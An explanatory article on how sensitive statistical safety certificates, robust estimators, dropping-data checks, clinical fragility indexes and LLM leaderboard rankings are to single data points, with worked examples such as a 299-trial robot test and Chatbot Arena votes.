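# How Sensitive Statistical Safety Certificates Are to Single Data Points

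## What a safety certificate claims and how one data point can change it

A statistical safety certificate is a statement, with a specified confidence, that a system's failure rate or some other measure of its risk is below a limit. The certifier computes it from data by a stated procedure. Manufacturers have long made these statements about hardware such as artificial heart valves. Researchers now also make them about learned systems, such as classifiers, robot controllers, language models and other programs trained on examples. Reading the code of such a program reveals little about how it will behave, so the argument for its safety depends heavily on counting outcomes in trials.

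When a safety certificate is based on counts, one recorded crash or one wrongly labelled test can change it from a pass to a fail. A data point here means one unit of evidence, such as a training example, a calibration example, a test trial, a simulation run or a benchmark task. Statisticians and engineers disagree about whether this sensitivity is a defect. Some think a conclusion that depends on a few observations deserves little trust. Others reply that the stated confidence already allows for it, or that a safety claim should fall when a failure is found. Much of the disagreement depends on what a certificate claims and what it means for one point to "change" it.

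### The parts of a certificate

Suppose a firm wants to certify that its warehouse robot stops when a person steps into its path. It has to settle the property, the population of situations, the limit, the confidence, the procedure and the data.

The property is the definition of a failure. For the robot, failure might mean only touching the person, or it might also include stopping less than half a metre away. A person or program must then apply the definition to every trial. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) call this judge a safety oracle in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. For harmful chatbot replies, the oracle may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The paper's mathematics takes the oracle's verdicts as given, so if a moderator judges replies carelessly, the certificate will reflect any mistakes in those verdicts.

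The population is the range of situations from which the trials are drawn, together with how often each one arises. Trials in bright, empty aisles do not support claims about crowded loading bays. Claims with similar wording can also refer to different populations. Nazeri and colleagues bound the chance of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt, where the only randomness is in the words the model generates. A 1% limit for that prompt is a different claim from a 1% limit across all the prompts users send.

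The limit is the failure rate that the firm promises to stay under, and it determines how much testing is needed. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this rule to a limit of one failure in a billion runs and calculates that the firm would need roughly three billion runs without a failure.

The confidence level describes the procedure over many uses. If certifiers applied a 95% procedure to many systems whose true failure rates exceed the limit, they would expect to pass at most one in twenty. This does not mean that this particular robot is safe with probability 95%, because that probability also depends on a prior belief about the robot.

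The procedure turns counts into a limit. For pass-or-fail trials, the usual choice is the exact binomial limit, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies (the rules by which a robot or a game-playing program picks its actions), uses this limit because its guarantee holds at every sample size and every true failure rate. The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, relies on a normal approximation and shrinks to the single value zero after a run with no failures, which would be an absurd limit to certify. The exact limit requires the trials to be independent draws from the same population, so *CORE-RL* resets its simulator to a fresh random state before every episode.

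A different procedure will give a different limit from the same counts, though the difference is often small. *SafeRestore* (2026), which concerns software that restores industrial images, recomputed a failing certificate without the correction for making two claims at once. One limit fell from 16.7% to 15.7% and the other from 16.2% to 15.2%, and the certificate still failed on both.

### Where a data point enters, and what can happen to it

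A learned system uses data in three places. Training examples shape the system. Calibration examples then set some adjustable part of it, such as the score above which a filter blocks a message. Test trials supply the counts used to calculate the certificate's limit.

Changing a test trial alters the robot's record but not the robot. Changing a training example alters the robot itself, perhaps imperceptibly, so strictly speaking the old trials are evidence about the previous robot. Changing a calibration example leaves the trained model alone but can shift the setting at which it operates, which can change the outcome of many trials at once. In *SafeRestore*, two of the repeated runs failed while the software was still tuning its threshold, before any limit was involved.

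These uses sometimes overlap. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) splits its examples into one set for generating candidate instructions to a filter, a second for choosing among the candidates and certifying the choice, and a third for a final evaluation. An example in the second set can change which candidate is chosen, and it also counts towards that candidate's limit. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes a related problem, in which the reliability figure may be too favourable if the assessor picks a classifier's operating point after seeing the test results. Making developers fix the operating point beforehand would avoid that, but somebody would then have to decide what happens after a failed test.

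The data can also change by one point in three ways. An investigator may remove a point, for example because a sensor failed during the trial. A reviewer may alter one, for example by changing a pass to a failure after rewatching the video. Or a new point may come from another trial or an incident report from the field. The arithmetic differs for each change, and people who discuss "sensitivity to one data point" do not always say which they mean.

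### A worked example: 299 trials without a failure

Suppose the target failure rate is 1%, the confidence is 95%, and the robot passes all of 299 independent trials. The exact upper limit, u, is the largest failure rate still compatible with that record. For E failures in n trials, *Available Guardrails* (2026) defines u as the failure rate at which the chance of seeing E or fewer failures equals the permitted error, here 5%. The certificate passes exactly when u is at or below the target.

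The chance of no failures in 299 trials is (1 − u)^299. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/299), or 0.997%, so the 1% claim passes. If one trial fails, the equation becomes (1 − u)^299 + 299u(1 − u)^298 = 0.05, where the factor of 299 counts the trials that could have been the failure. The solution is then about 1.58%.

| Change to the evidence | Failures / trials | Exact 95% upper limit | 1% claim |
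|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 299 | 0.997% | passes |
| Remove one pass | 0 / 298 | 1.0002% | fails |
| Turn one pass into a failure | 1 / 299 | 1.58% | fails |
| Add one pass | 0 / 300 | 0.994% | passes |
| Add one failure | 1 / 300 | 1.57% | fails |

Removing any one of the 299 passes narrowly reverses the decision. The passes are interchangeable, so no particular trial is suspect. The decision reverses because 299 is the smallest number of trials that can support a 1% claim at 95% confidence with no failures. The same happens in much smaller tests. For 90% reliability at 95% confidence, *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) lists 29 units if none may fracture, 46 if one may, 61 if two may and 75 if three may. Removing one of the 29 units makes that claim fail too. Such a reversal mainly reflects the choice of a minimum sample size and is little evidence about the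 product.

Changing one pass to a failure raises the limit by 0.58 percentage points, about 170 times as much as removing a pass did. To make the 1% claim again, the firm would need 473 trials with no more than that one failure. Nazeri and colleagues observed the same behaviour when they plotted exact limits against the number of sampled replies, with the curves jumping abruptly when harmful replies appeared.

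Whether a decision flips is a separate question from how far the limit moves. Removing one pass from the 299-trial certificate flips the decision but hardly moves the limit. With 1,000 trials and no failures, the limit is 0.30%. Turning one of those passes into a failure raises it to 0.47%, a movement about fifty times larger than in the 299-trial case, but the 1% claim still passes comfortably. A reviewer who hears only that "one point changes the result" can't tell whether the decision flipped or how far the limit moved.

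Small choices in the procedure can have the same effect as a lost trial. The 3/n rule of thumb gives 1.003% for 299 trials, which is too high to support the claim. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which divides the permitted 5% equally between a lower and an upper limit. Its upper limit on the robot's record is 1.23%, and the firm would need 368 clean trials to get it under 1%. The exact limit is also slightly stricter than the stated 95% confidence level requires. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) attributes this to counts being whole numbers. In the 299-trial test, a robot that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass with probability 4.95%, just under the permitted 5%.

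A good robot can also fail the test. *Available Guardrails* shows how to calculate, before testing, how often a system with a given true error rate will earn its certificate. For example, a robot that fails on average once in a thousand trials will pass a zero-failure test of 299 trials only about 74% of the time. A single failure can therefore deny a certificate to a system whose error rate is a tenth of the allowed limit. The test's designer accepts this risk to keep the number of trials small.

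### Leave-one-out analysis

The table's second row is a small leave-one-out analysis, the most direct of the three standard tools for measuring the effect of single points. The analyst removes each data point in turn, recomputes the result and compares it with the original. The method is exact and works for any procedure the analyst can rerun.

How much one data point can change a result depends on the procedure, as the mean and the median show. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, revisited a data set of ten differences in extra sleep between two sleeping drugs. The four smallest were 0.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 hours, two were 1.3 hours, and the other four were 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6 hours. Removing 4.6 lowers the mean from 1.58 to 1.24, and removing 0.0 instead raises it to 1.76. The median stays at 1.30 whichever value is removed. Textbooks had used these numbers for decades as an example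 of normally distributed data, although, as Hampel complained, a scatter diagram clearly shows one point far from the rest.

The same idea applies to training examples but takes much more computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define an example's leave-one-out influence as the change in the model's error on a test case after retraining without that example. Measuring this for all n examples takes n + 1 training runs. Modern training also starts from random settings and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data can disagree about a test case. To separate an example's effect from this noise, the analyst has to repeat each run many times, and halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many models.

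Leave-one-out analysis can also miss the influence of groups, however much computing power is available, because it considers only one point at a time. Related training examples often act together, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group's effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects. If two near-duplicates make each other redundant, deleting either one changes nothing, so the analysis detects no influence from either, even if deleting both would change the result.

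The results also hold only for the data set analysed. Algorithmic stability is the corresponding property of a learning procedure in general, meaning that its output changes little when one training point is removed or replaced. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) distinguishes worst-case stability, which limits the change from any replacement in any possible data set, from average-case stability, which limits the change averaged over the points. It also notes that a procedure that ignores the data and always returns the same answer is perfectly stable. A certifier who rejected every system would be perfectly stable too, so insensitivity alone does not make a certificate good.

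### The influence function

Retraining thousands of times is often out of the question, and an analyst may want to know about points that have not occurred yet. The influence function deals with both by replacing removal with a very small nudge. Think of an estimate as a rule T applied to a distribution F of data. Shrink F slightly, to a share 1 − ε, and give the remaining share ε to a single value x. Hampel's definition is the rate at which the estimate responds:

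IF(x; T, F) = lim (ε → 0) of [ T((1 − ε)F + εδ_x) − T(F) ] / ε

Here δ_x is a distribution with all its weight at x. Roughly, as Hampel put it, the influence function (IF) measures how much one additional observation at x would change the estimate. With n existing points, the actual change is about IF divided by n + 1.

If F has mean μ, the nudged distribution has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting μ and dividing by ε gives the influence of x on the mean, x − μ, which grows in size without limit as x moves away from μ. The influence of x on the median depends only on which side of the median x falls. For the standard normal distribution, the lecture notes *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* give an influence of √(π/2), about 1.25, for every x above the median and −√(π/2) for every x below it, so an observation at 2 has the same influence as one at two million.

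The notes also connect the influence function to leave-one-out analysis. Removing one of n points is equivalent to giving it an extra weight of −1/(n − 1), so the influence function predicts the effect of removal without a recomputation. On the sleep data, the influence of the value 4.6 on the mean is 4.6 − 1.58 = 3.02. Multiplying this by −1/9 gives a predicted change of −0.34, which matches the drop from 1.58 to 1.24. The prediction is exact because the mean changes linearly with the weight. For most other procedures it is an approximation, and its accuracy for large neural networks is disputed.

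An influence analysis of the estimated failure rate can be correct and still miss the fragility of the certificate built on it. The observed failure rate is a mean of zeros and ones, so when all 299 trials are passes, a new failure has influence 1 and a pass has influence 0. Removing one pass still reverses the decision, because the certified limit depends on the number of trials as well as the distribution of the data. The influence function depends only on the distribution, which is the same for 298 passes out of 298 as for 299 out of 299.

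### The breakdown point

Influence functions give a straight-line prediction of how small disturbances in the data change an estimate. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalled that he had always thought they needed some indication of how far from the starting distribution this prediction remains useful. He used the breakdown point, the fraction of bad data at which an estimate becomes worthless. His rule of thumb was that the prediction is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

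The commonly used finite-sample version goes back to Donoho and Huber in 1983. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines it as k/n, where k is the smallest number of the n data points whose replacement by arbitrary values can push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, k is 1, so the breakdown point is 1/n. For the median, k is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, which is 5 for the ten sleep differences. If a slipped decimal had turned 4.6 into 46, the mean would have risen to 5.72 and the median would have stayed at 1.30.

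Published breakdown points sometimes differ because papers use different conventions to describe the same behaviour. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) reports the largest fraction of bad points that an estimate can withstand, which is 0 for the mean and 0.4 for the median of ten values. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) adds bad points to the sample, whereas Donoho and Huber replaced good ones, so its breakdown point for the mean is 1/(N + 1).

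A more serious complication is that the breakdown point can depend on the sample. Davies and Gather give an example using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread reputed to withstand corruption of almost half the data. Five of their eleven values equal 1.3. Replacing a single value of 1.0 with another 1.3, which is not an outlier, makes more than half the values equal. The measured spread then falls to zero, which by convention counts as breakdown.

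Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, describe the finite-sample breakdown point as the number of arbitrarily bad observations a statistic can tolerate before it gives arbitrarily bad results. This definition is hard to apply to a safety certificate because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, and the exact limit reaches 100% only if all 299 trials are failures. If reaching 100% counts as breakdown, the certificate looks as robust as a procedure can be, even though changing one trial reverses its decision. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, consider finite changes instead. Their threshold breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data whose replacement moves a result by a chosen amount, and their decision breakdown point is the smallest fraction whose replacement reverses a pass-or-fail decision. For the 299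 trials, the decision breakdown point is 1/299.

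## The view that a conclusion a few points can overturn should not be relied on

One changed trial in 299 can reverse the robot's certificate. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) makes a detailed case for worrying about this kind of sensitivity. Its subject is economics, where governments use studies of some thousands of households to make decisions for other places and later years. Those households are never a perfect random sample of the people a policy will affect. Some refuse to answer, surveyors lose or garble some records, and the world changes between the study and the decision. Researchers usually hope that these departures are small and that small departures do little harm. But suppose that removing 0.1% of the sample turns a significant rise in household spending into a significant fall. A slightly different population might well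 lack whatever those few households contributed, so the study gives weak grounds for expecting a rise there.

Broderick and colleagues do not dispute that the original analysis may still be valid by the usual rules of sampling. But they argue that much of the standard theory grew out of randomised farm trials, where independent variation between fields describes the uncertainty well, and that this description fits trials of anti-poverty programmes less well. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, extend the argument to biology and call the assumption that present and future samples come independently from one population "always false". In their data on gut cells from healthy and ill people, removing one cell out of more than a thousand could change two or three of the ten top-ranked groups of genes.

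Broderick and colleagues would keep a fragile result rather than discard it, but report its sensitivity beside it and treat it as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations. Even this milder conclusion would weaken a safety certificate, because its only use is to support claims about situations the robot has not yet encountered.

### How the dropping-data check works

A dropping-data check searches for a small set of data points whose removal reverses a conclusion. Trying every set is impractical. There are more than a billion ways to remove four points from 400, so rerunning a one-second analysis for each would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead use calculus to find a promising set.

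The analyst starts by putting a weight on every data point. A weight of 1 means that the point counts as usual, and a weight of 0 means that it is gone. Weights in between have no practical meaning, but they let the analyst treat the result as a smooth function of the weights and differentiate it. Many common methods, including linear regression and maximum likelihood, fit their parameters θ by solving an equation of this form:

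Σ wₙ G(θ, dₙ) = 0

Here G(θ, dₙ) is the pull of data point dₙ on the parameters, and at the solution the pulls cancel out. Differentiating this equation shows how the parameters respond to each weight:

dθ/dwₙ = −H⁻¹ G(θ, dₙ), where H = Σ ∂G(θ, dₙ)/∂θ

The matrix H is the same for every point, so the computer calculates it once and combines it with each point's pull. Applying the chain rule again gives the derivative of whatever result the analyst cares about. This derivative is the point's influence score, ψₙ. Multiplying it by the number of points gives the influence function at that point.

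Removing a point takes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the result is −ψₙ. For a set of points, the predicted change is the sum of the individual changes. The analyst therefore ranks the points by how far removing each one would move the result towards reversal, then adds up the largest effects until the total exceeds Δ, the distance between the result and the value at which the conclusion reverses. These steps take one fit, one quick calculation per point and a sort. Finally, the analyst removes the chosen points and fits the model again.

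The ten sleep differences that Hampel revisited have a mean of 1.58 hours. Suppose someone concludes from this that the average difference is above 1.2 hours. For a mean, a point's influence score is its distance from the mean divided by the number of points, which is 0.302 for the value 4.6 and 0.082 for the value 2.4. Based on these scores, removing the first value should lower the mean to 1.278, and removing both should lower it to 1.196, just below the threshold. The actual mean of the remaining eight values is 1.10, so the conclusion does reverse. The prediction was too high because the influence scores still divide by ten when only eight points remain.

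The same steps work for different conclusions. The analyst differentiates the estimate to test whether an effect could change sign, or the end of the confidence interval nearest zero to test whether the effect could lose statistical significance. That endpoint also shifts as points lose weight.

The last step, the refit, makes a positive finding trustworthy. If the conclusion reverses when the analyst reruns the original analysis without the chosen points, then removing that many points can reverse it, however poor the approximation used to choose them. The refit gives an exact lower bound on the largest change that removing that many points can cause. It also exposes bad predictions. In one complicated model, Broderick and colleagues removed points that were predicted to lower a variance, but the variance rose when they refit the model.

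Influential points can mask one another, so a search may fail to find a few points that would overturn the conclusion even when they exist.

### Results in economics

The most striking example is a randomised trial of microcredit, meaning small loans to poor households, among some 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect of access to loans on business profits was −4.55 dollars a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88, so it was indistinguishable from zero. The influence scores predicted that removing one household would raise the estimate by 4.95 dollars. Broderick and colleagues removed it, and the estimate rose to +0.40. Removing 15 households, fewer than one in a thousand, gave a significant gain of 7.03 dollars. Removing 14 households chosen to push the other way gave a significant loss of 10.96 dollars. Slides by Giordano, Meager and Broderick (2022) for a talk with the same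 title give disinvesting in microcredit as the policy implication of the original result.

The Mexican study was the most sensitive of the seven microcredit trials that Broderick and colleagues checked, even though it had the largest sample. The smallest trial, in Mongolia, had about 1,000 households, and changing the sign of its estimate required removing 16 of them.

Statistically strong results can also be fragile. In 2008 the state of Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A year after enrolment, the winners reported better health on seven measures, most with p-values well below 0.01. For most of these measures, removing less than 1% of roughly 22,000 people was enough to produce a significant effect in the opposite direction. For one measure of healthy days, removing 10 people made the benefit statistically insignificant.

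Other results held up much better. A well-known study of Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households, found that spending rose among both those households and their better-off neighbours. In the last period studied, the finding for poor households remained statistically significant until 435 data points, about 4% of the sample, were removed, while the finding for the neighbours lost significance after three were removed. The neighbours' result was this fragile even though the original researchers had already excluded neighbours with extremely high spending.

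Broderick and colleagues explain the difference between robust and fragile results mainly by a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is Δ, the distance to reversal. The noise measures the spread of the influence scores, and for a simple average it equals the standard deviation of the data. The method predicts that removing a given share of the data will reverse the conclusion when

Δ / noise ≤ shape

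The shape depends mostly on the share of data removed. For a share of 1%, it is 0.0266 if the influence scores follow a normal distribution, and it can't exceed about 0.1 whatever their distribution. So if an average of normally distributed data lies within roughly 2.7% of a standard deviation of its threshold, removing the right 1% of the data will reverse the conclusion. This holds for a million points as well as for a thousand, because the noise and the shape, unlike the standard error, don't shrink towards zero as data accumulate.

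A conclusion can be fragile even when the data are good. In simulations with 5,000 points, a correct model and no data errors, conclusions were still fragile when the signal was small relative to the noise. Broderick and colleagues think an investigator in that position may have to ask a different question or find different data. They also show that a finding of "no significant effect" is always fragile in a large enough sample, whatever share of the data the search is allowed to remove. A developer relies on such a finding when arguing that an updated system is safe because its failure rate does not differ significantly from the old one's.

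### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues, including Broderick, applied the check to leaderboards that rank language models, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Their main example is Chatbot Arena, a website where a user sends a prompt to two models and votes for the better answer.

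The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also suits sports results. It gives every competitor i a score θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of votes. The scores are fitted to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. To handle ties, Chatbot Arena counts each clear vote as two identical results and each tie as one win and one loss.

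In this statistical model, the more unexpected a vote is, the more it pulls on the scores. If the scores give the stronger model a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls with a strength of 0.05 and a loss with a strength of 0.95, nineteen times as much. A top model's loss to a much weaker one is therefore a natural candidate for the search.

The search found two such votes among 57,477, and removing them changed the top-ranked model. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ projects to put on a CV. Both preferred a weak model's answer to GPT-4-0125-preview's. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which model led originally, but removing a model's losses can only raise its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have overtaken GPT-4-1106-preview. When they showed both pairs of answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, it favoured the rejected answer both times. In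 MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), Broderick suggested that such voters might have mis-clicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other leaderboards and on two sports:

| Data set | Judged by | Comparisons | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | site users | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
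| NBA basketball | match results | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | site users | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | site users | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | site users | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (set questions) | language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
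| ATP tennis | match results | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench (set questions) | experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Shares and counts can give different impressions. Tennis looks robust as a percentage, but six matches decide who comes first.

Removing votes at random had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, about 575 of them, the top model kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. On every other data set, the top model kept its place in all 100 trials. This is reassuring if votes go missing by chance, but less so if future users differ systematically from past ones, which is the case that worries Broderick and her colleagues.

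Allowing for sampling error helped only partly. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks in which one model counts as better than another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap, so several models can share first place. Changing which models ranked first took 29 votes instead of two.

### Why some leaderboards were more robust

MT-bench was the only language-model leaderboard whose top model stayed first when the search could remove up to 1% of the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because its 80 questions were carefully designed to bring out differences in skills such as mathematics and reasoning, and its judges were experts, mostly graduate students. Chatbot Arena accepts any prompt its users send, including requests for poems and film recommendations, for which even an attentive voter may have little basis for choosing between two strong models.

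The expert judges can't fully explain the difference. When a language model judged the MT-bench answers instead, overturning the result still required removing 1.67% of the comparisons, several hundred times the share for Chatbot Arena. MT-bench also compares only six models, against 64 in the Chatbot Arena data, so a close rival at the top is less likely. The study did not separate these possible causes.

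Huang and colleagues tested the effect of close margins directly. When they excluded every comparison involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. When they excluded the second- to fifth-placed models, it required removing 63. Wider gaps made the top ranking much harder to change, though 63 votes is still only about 0.1% of the data. To widen the gaps, they recommend asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that discriminate better between models, and having mediators check the votes.

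Later work agrees that margins matter, though the exact counts depend on the search. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, needed five removals to change the leader in the same Chatbot Arena data. On WebDev Arena they needed 179, where Huang and colleagues had needed 18. Reversing votes instead of removing them took only 12. Each count is an upper bound on the number of changes needed, because a better search may find a smaller set. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the overtaking model to lead by more than the confidence intervals allowed for, it took about 13 times as many changes on average.

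*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) instead calculates how many forged votes a comparison between two models can tolerate. In about 1.67 million Chatbot Arena votes, some well-separated pairs could tolerate around 2,000 forgeries, but for the closest pairs the method could not certify which model ranked higher.

### What carries over to safety certificates

A leaderboard only compares models with each other, so even the top one may be unsafe, or all of them may be safe. The consequences of an error also differ. Someone who picks the second-best of two nearly equal chatbots loses little, whereas a wrongly certified robot may injure someone.

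When a result is close to a pass-or-fail limit, a tiny change can reverse the decision, just as a tiny change in score can swap the ranking of two closely matched models. Certificates may be especially vulnerable to this because testing is expensive, which gives firms a reason to stop at the minimum sample size, as with the robot's 299 trials.

Only some certificates rest on a fitted model. Suppose the warehouse firm fits a line to its robot's stopping distance at different speeds and certifies the predicted distance at top speed. Broderick and colleagues show that the influential points in such a regression combine an unusual input with a large error. One odd stop at high speed could decide the certificate, and the dropping-data check would be a sensible way to look for it. An exact limit based on counts has no fitted line or scores. Its passes are interchangeable, so none stands out for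 inspection as the two suspicious votes did, and the analyst can calculate the effect of any change exactly.

Removing data points is also a poor way to test a clean record. If the firm had run 1,000 trials with no failures, changing five passes to failures would overturn its 1% claim. Overturning the claim by removal would mean discarding 702 passes, which makes the certificate look extremely robust. Conversely, a firm with one failure in 300 trials could keep its certificate by removing that failure, the data point a safety assessor would most want to retain.

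The worry about unfamiliar populations applies fully to certificates, and a different calculation expresses it better. Suppose a small share of future situations is unlike anything in the tests and the robot fails in all of them, while its failure rate in all others equals the certified upper limit. After 1,000 clean trials that limit is 0.30%, so the overall failure rate stays within 1% as long as no more than about one situation in 142 is of the new kind. After 299 clean trials the limit is 0.997%, and no more than about one situation in 32,000 can be of the new kind.

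## The view that confidence intervals already account for influential points

A confidence interval that only just excludes zero already shows that a result is weak. On this view, a dropping-data check mostly finds borderline results that anyone could have recognized from the interval. The microcredit trial in Mexico fits this view well. Broderick and colleagues reversed the sign of its estimate by removing one household, but the original 95% interval ran from about −16 to +7 dollars, so the sign was already uncertain.

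Medical researchers have been having a similar argument for more than a decade, about a measure of their own called the fragility index.

### The fragility index

The fragility index is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a clinical trial to lose statistical significance. A trial is conventionally significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment made no difference. Walsh and colleagues proposed the index in 2014. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) describes a forerunner by Feinstein, who measured how far an estimate moves when two outcomes change.

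To calculate the index, the analyst takes the group with fewer events, changes one of its patients from "no event" to "event", recomputes the p-value with Fisher's exact test, and repeats these steps until the p-value reaches 0.05. Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, give an example with 50 patients in each group. Treatment succeeds for 40 patients in the experimental group and 26 in the control group, so the p-value is 0.006. Changing three of the 40 successes to failures raises the p-value to about 0.04, and changing a fourth raises it to about 0.06, so the index is 4.

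Real trials often have fragility indexes just as low or lower. Itaya, Isobe and colleagues (2022), in *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19*, calculated the index for 47 trials with a total of 138,235 participants. The median was 4, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 1 to 11. In 26 trials, the index was 1% of the sample or less. The five vaccine trials had a much higher median, 119. Itaya and colleagues advised doctors and policymakers not to rely heavily on single trials, but added that a low index does not make a trial untrustworthy and that small trials remain useful when pooled.

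Reviewers often compare the index with the number of patients who dropped out of a trial. If the number of dropouts exceeds the index, they conclude that the missing outcomes could have reversed the result. Oeding and colleagues object that adding a patient differs from changing one patient's outcome. In their example, adding two missing patients to each group, with the least favourable outcomes, raises the p-value only to 0.023. Reversing the result takes eight missing patients, twice the index. The difference matters much less for the warehouse robot, whose limit rises by almost the same amount whether the firm adds a failed trial or changes a pass to a failure.

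### Does the index add anything to the p-value?

Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022), in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, regard the fragility index as "no more than a transformed P value". Across 87 publications on children's surgery, they found a rank correlation of −0.71 between the index and the p-value, where −1 would mean that the two ranked the trials in exactly opposite order. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* reports −0.857 for 66 trials, and a correlation of 0.437 between the index and sample size. In the COVID-19 trials, the median index also rose as p-values fell, from 1 for p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, to 4 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 12 for those below 0.001.

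*The fragility index*, a study of head and neck cancer trials, found that the index correlated more weakly with the p-value (−0.367) than with sample size (0.514). The study measured linear association, which may understate the curved relationship between the index and the p-value. It defended the index on the grounds that many small trials had p-values below 0.05 but depended on very few patients.

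The p-value alone does not determine the index. Schröder and colleagues found an index of 1 in trials with p-values from 0.003 to 0.039 and between 30 and 243 patients. They criticize the index for giving the same score to quite different strengths of evidence. They also compare two imaginary trials, both with a p-value of 0.02. In the small trial, 1 of 100 treated patients and 9 of 100 untreated patients have a bad outcome, compared with 200 of 4,000 and 250 of 4,000 in the large trial. The index is 1 for the small trial and 9 for the large one, although the treatment looks far more effective in the small one. They consider this especially unfair to children's surgery, where rare conditions keep trials small.

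Dividing by sample size reverses the ranking, because one patient in 200 is 0.5% of the small trial and nine in 8,000 is 0.11% of the large one. The large trial is more exposed if clinics record a fixed share of outcomes wrongly, but the small trial is more exposed if a handful of errors is equally likely in either. A p-value can't show which error pattern is more realistic, because it is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct.

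Schröder and colleagues also argue that trials are fragile by design. Trialists usually recruit just enough patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, so a successful trial should have a p-value slightly below 0.05. This is somewhat overstated, because if the effect is as large as planned, half of such trials should have p-values below about 0.005. But the general point holds, and it also applies to the robot, because a firm that runs the minimum of 299 trials has chosen a design in which one failure overturns the result.

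Alexander and colleagues defend the index as a stricter test. Significance only requires an index above zero, so a reader who insists on at least five, say, will accept fewer false positives. They object, however, that the index relies on unusual patients. In one simulated trial, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 controls have an event, and the difference is not significant. Changing seven outcomes would make it significant, but all seven must come from the 15 controls who had an event, who are only 1.9% of the participants. Alexander and colleagues therefore propose using the smallest number of patients for which more than half of all sets of that size could reverse the result. For the robot's 299 passes, both versions give 1, because every trial is typical.

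For a certificate based on counts, the sceptics are right that such an index adds no information. The exact limit and the number of changed outcomes that would overturn the claim both depend only on the number of trials and the number of failures, so anyone with those two counts can work out the index. It may still be worth printing, because people can compare it with errors they know about. If the firm's reviewers overlook a failure in one trial out of every 200, a record of 1,000 apparently clean trials would include about five missed failures, enough to overturn the firm's 1% claim.

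### Removing data compared with the margin of error

For averages and fitted models, whether a confidence interval already covers what a dropping-data check finds depends heavily on the sample size.

Take the average of normally distributed data. The top 1% of values lie on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Removing them lowers the mean by 0.01 × 2.67 / 0.99, or about 0.027 standard deviations, and this is roughly true whatever the sample size. The 95% margin of error is 1.96/√n standard deviations, which shrinks as data accumulate. The two are equal when

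n = (1.96 / 0.0269)² ≈ 5,300

| Data points | 95% margin of error, in standard deviations | Shift from removing the top 1% | Top values to remove to shift the mean by one margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | about 0.027 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.027 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 70 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.027 | about 195 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.027 | about 550 |

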